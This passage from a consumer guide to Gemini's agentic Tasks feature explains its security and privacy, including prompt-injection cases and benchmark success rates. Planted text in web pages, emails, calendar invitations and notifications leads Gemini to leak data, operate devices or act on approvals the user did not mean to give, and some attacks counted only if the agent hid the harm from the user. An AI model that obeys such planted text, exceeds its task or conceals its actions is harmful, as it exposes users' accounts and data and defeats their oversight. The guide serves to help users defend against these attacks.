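| Refusal of prohibited tasks | Plainly harmful requests | An ordinary action with a harmful purpose, such as forwarding an email to a thief |
| Confirmation | A message or purchase that the user recognises as wrong | A step that needs no approval, or one the user approves without reading |

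A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. With hardware isolation, the processor helps keep each virtual machine's memory separate from the others'. If a web page tricked Gemini into running a malicious program, the program should not be able to reach anyone else's account. Google's own security staff regularly attack the system to look for gaps.

Isolation doesn't prevent Gemini from misusing the access it needs for its work. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a 2025 flaw in which planted text made Gemini send the user's saved information and location to an attacker by including them in the address of a page it opened on the attacker's website. Google had already restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but this attack used the browsing tool, which Gemini was allowed to use. A virtual machine would not have prevented the leak, because the agent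 has to contact websites to do tasks such as booking a hotel. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The local browser also runs on the user's computer, outside Google's virtual machine, and has all the user's Chrome sign-ins. On a Mac, Gemini can edit files in any folder the user has connected. The remote browser is therefore safer for errands on unfamiliar websites, provided the user hasn't used it to sign in to anything important.

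The filters have to keep changing because attackers change their methods. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on behalf of Google's AI security team that these attacks aren't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

### How often attacks succeed

Nobody appears to have published an attack success rate for Tasks or for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The available figures come from tests of older Gemini models, mostly in software that researchers built, without all of Google's protections. They range from under 3% to over 90%, partly because some tests let the attacker keep trying.

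*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of repeated attacks by testing seven AI models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks that contained planted instructions. It revised each attack that failed and tried again, making up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks on which an attack worked for three of the models. The last two columns separate attacks meant only to influence the agent's answer from those meant to make it change something in a website or app.

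| Model | Original attack | After revisions | Revised attacks on the answer | Revised attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 40.57% | 7.90% |

The last column matters most for an agent that runs errands. Attackers could make Gemini 3.1 Pro change something in more than four-fifths of those tasks, compared with about one in 13 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Much better resistance was therefore possible with models of that period, but the researchers could still mislead all seven models on 284 tasks, or 28%.

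Real attackers may get fewer chances to revise, since they usually don't see how a stranger's agent responded. But they could practise on their own Gemini accounts first, which costs nothing now that Tasks is free.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) also included browser tests, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model. Planted instructions succeeded in 62.2% of cases, and harmful requests made directly by the user succeeded in 35.3%. Most other models refused these direct requests. Attacks that stole data or interfered with the browser were among the most successful.

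A public competition produced much lower figures. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 8.5%, according to Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, which ran the competition. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 0.5% of attempts.

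Those percentages count every attempt, including clumsy ones. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and the participants had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation. In the competition, a model's developer and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did, so users can't assume that Gemini 4's greater ability makes it safe.

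Training helps Gemini resist planted instructions, but many attacks still succeed. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, trained Gemini on examples of attacks and tested it with an automated method that keeps revising its planted text. SecurityWeek reports that in an email test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

Google could make comparisons easier by publishing such rates for each release. VentureBeat found that Google's safety document for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates, whereas Anthropic published rates for four kinds of agent use.

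### Flaws in Google's released products

Security researchers have also attacked the versions of Gemini that people were using. Their work doesn't give a success rate for ordinary use, but it shows how an attacker could reach a user.

In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent emails and calendar invitations containing planted instructions. Gemini read and followed the instructions only when the user asked about their messages or events. In some cases, it switched on a home appliance, started a video recording through Zoom or revealed the user's location. After Google added protections, the researchers lowered their risk assessment to between "very low" and "medium".

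SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes a similar flaw that the security company Miggo found. An attacker could hide a request in the description of a calendar invitation, and Gemini could then expose details of the user's private meetings. Google has fixed this flaw too. It also fixed a 2025 flaw in Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for businesses, and confirmed that finding to SecurityWeek.

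None of these researchers tested Tasks in its November form, but their methods remain relevant because strangers can still send emails and invitations. Schedules may make an attack easier. In the 2025 attacks, the user had to ask a question before Gemini read the planted text, but if Gemini is scheduled to check the mail every evening, it will read the text without anyone asking.

### Why approval is a weak safeguard

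Google describes the user's "active supervision" as the most important protection. But the product runs up to 15 tasks in the background, which makes them hard to supervise, and people are poor at reading prompts they see often.

No published study examines how Tasks users respond to confirmation prompts, but studies of earlier software offer some evidence. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of its warnings about malware and scam sites.

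The second result suggests that people don't ignore every warning. Warnings about insecure connections were often false alarms, which may have taught users to dismiss them. If Gemini asks for approval 20 times a week and the step is fine every time, its users may learn to approve steps without checking them.

Reading carefully may not be enough either. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attack on Gemini through Android notifications, which the security company SafeBreach disclosed in June. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026), attackers could hide the real question in a language the user didn't know, or in a part of the message that Gemini didn't read aloud. The user would say yes to one thing, and Gemini would treat the answer as permission for another. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and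 Google improved its filters that November.

If users choose "Always allow" for harmless actions, the remaining prompts may be few enough that they read them. The privacy notice also lists three stricter choices, "Don't allow", "Allow once" and "Allow for this chat".

### What Gemini shares with websites and businesses

Gemini may give a website the user's name, address, contact details, preferences and files, including information from Connected Apps. Google says Gemini shares what the task needs. A restaurant needs a name and phone number for a booking. If Gemini also mentions that the dinner is for a job interview, the user can't retract that. The restaurant keeps the information under its own privacy policy, even if the user deletes the task.

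Google's privacy notice for phone calls covers only calls made from Pixel phones. Gemini may give the business the name, email address and phone number that the user has approved, but not health information. Google stores the transcript on its servers and keeps the audio only on the phone. It doesn't use either to train AI models.

Those rules may not all apply to Tasks calls. Google wrote the notice in October, before it released them, and a user can start a Tasks call from a web browser, with no phone to store the recording. Until Google explains where it keeps these recordings, the safest assumption is that it stores both the audio and the transcript.

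### What Google keeps, and who may read it

Besides sign-in cookies, Google collects page content and screen captures from the remote browser. Gemini runs code on a separate remote computer, which saves programs and working files that can contain private information from the user's email or documents. A malicious program could also survive there between sessions, which is another reason to clear that computer.

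To delete the browser data, the user opens Gemini on the web, selects "Settings & help", then the agent's settings, and clicks "Delete" under "Delete remote browser data". The remote computer has its own button on the same page. Google's October instructions still labelled this page "Gemini Spark".

| Action | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete remote browser data | Saved browsing data and sign-ins on Google's computers | Chrome data on the user's computer |
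| Delete remote computer data | Code and working files | Documents saved in Drive |
| Delete Gemini activity | Saved chats and task activity | Remote browser and computer data; chats that reviewers have seen |
| Disconnect an app | Gemini's future access through that connection | Information Gemini has already saved or sent |
| Turn Tasks off | Remote browser and computer data; on a Mac, access to connected folders | Task threads, paused schedules, files and local Chrome data |

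The remote browser works only if the user leaves "Keep Activity" on. Google may then use saved activity, including information from websites the user visits with Gemini, to train its AI models. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, also read a sample of chats. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to those companies, but a name or address in the text could still identify someone.

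Turning the setting off keeps future chats out of training, unless the user sends feedback, but it also disables the remote browser and the connection to Google Workspace. So there is no obvious way to use the main features of Tasks while opting out of training. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, which the user can shorten to three months. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

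Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements. But if a user adds a product to the Google shopping basket from Gemini, Google saves the basket and order data in Wallet and may use that data for advertising, depending on the user's settings.

### Precautions, starting with the worst harm

The worst outcome is a stranger getting into the user's accounts or private information, because nobody can take back leaked data. The mailbox needs the most protection, since other companies send password-reset links there. It is best to connect Google Workspace only for errands that need it, and to avoid combining it with browsing unfamiliar sites.

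For example, Gemini can compare party venues in the remote browser with Workspace disconnected, and the parent can reconnect it later to check the calendar. Schedules that depend on Workspace won't work until then. Disconnecting Workspace isn't enough in the local browser, where Gemini may still be able to open Gmail as a website.

Some errands are better done by hand, including banking, tax returns, medical and legal matters, password changes and anything involving an employer's confidential files. A mistake could do harm that far outweighs the few minutes Gemini saves, and a reviewer might read the task.

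The next risk is unwanted purchases. A spending cap and a credit card limit the loss, and the user should approve each order individually. For messages and files, asking Gemini for a draft or a list of proposed changes prevents most of the damage. Errors in private notes or calendar entries are usually easy enough to correct afterwards.

Before approving a step, the user should check whether it makes sense for the errand. Gemini doesn't need to open the mailbox to compare chargers, so a request to do so may be a sign of planted instructions. The user should then check exactly what information Gemini will send and to whom. It's safer to read an important request on the screen than to answer it by voice, and it's safer to decline a request if it contains text the user can't understand.

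If Gemini has already done something wrong, the order of the next steps matters:

1. Stop the whole task from its text box and pause its schedules.
2. If Gemini spent money, contact the shop or the card issuer. Lock the card if a thief may have its details.
3. If a sign-in may have leaked, change the password and sign out of other devices. In Gmail, look for forwarding addresses and filters that you didn't create.
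4. Save screenshots of the task thread, the approval prompt and the list of files Gemini used.
5. Delete the remote browser and remote computer data, or turn Tasks off.
6. Tell anyone who received a wrong message or whose information Gemini exposed.
7. Report the error with a thumbs-down. Google's reviewers may then read the conversation and any emails or files in it, so leave this step out if the material is too private to share.
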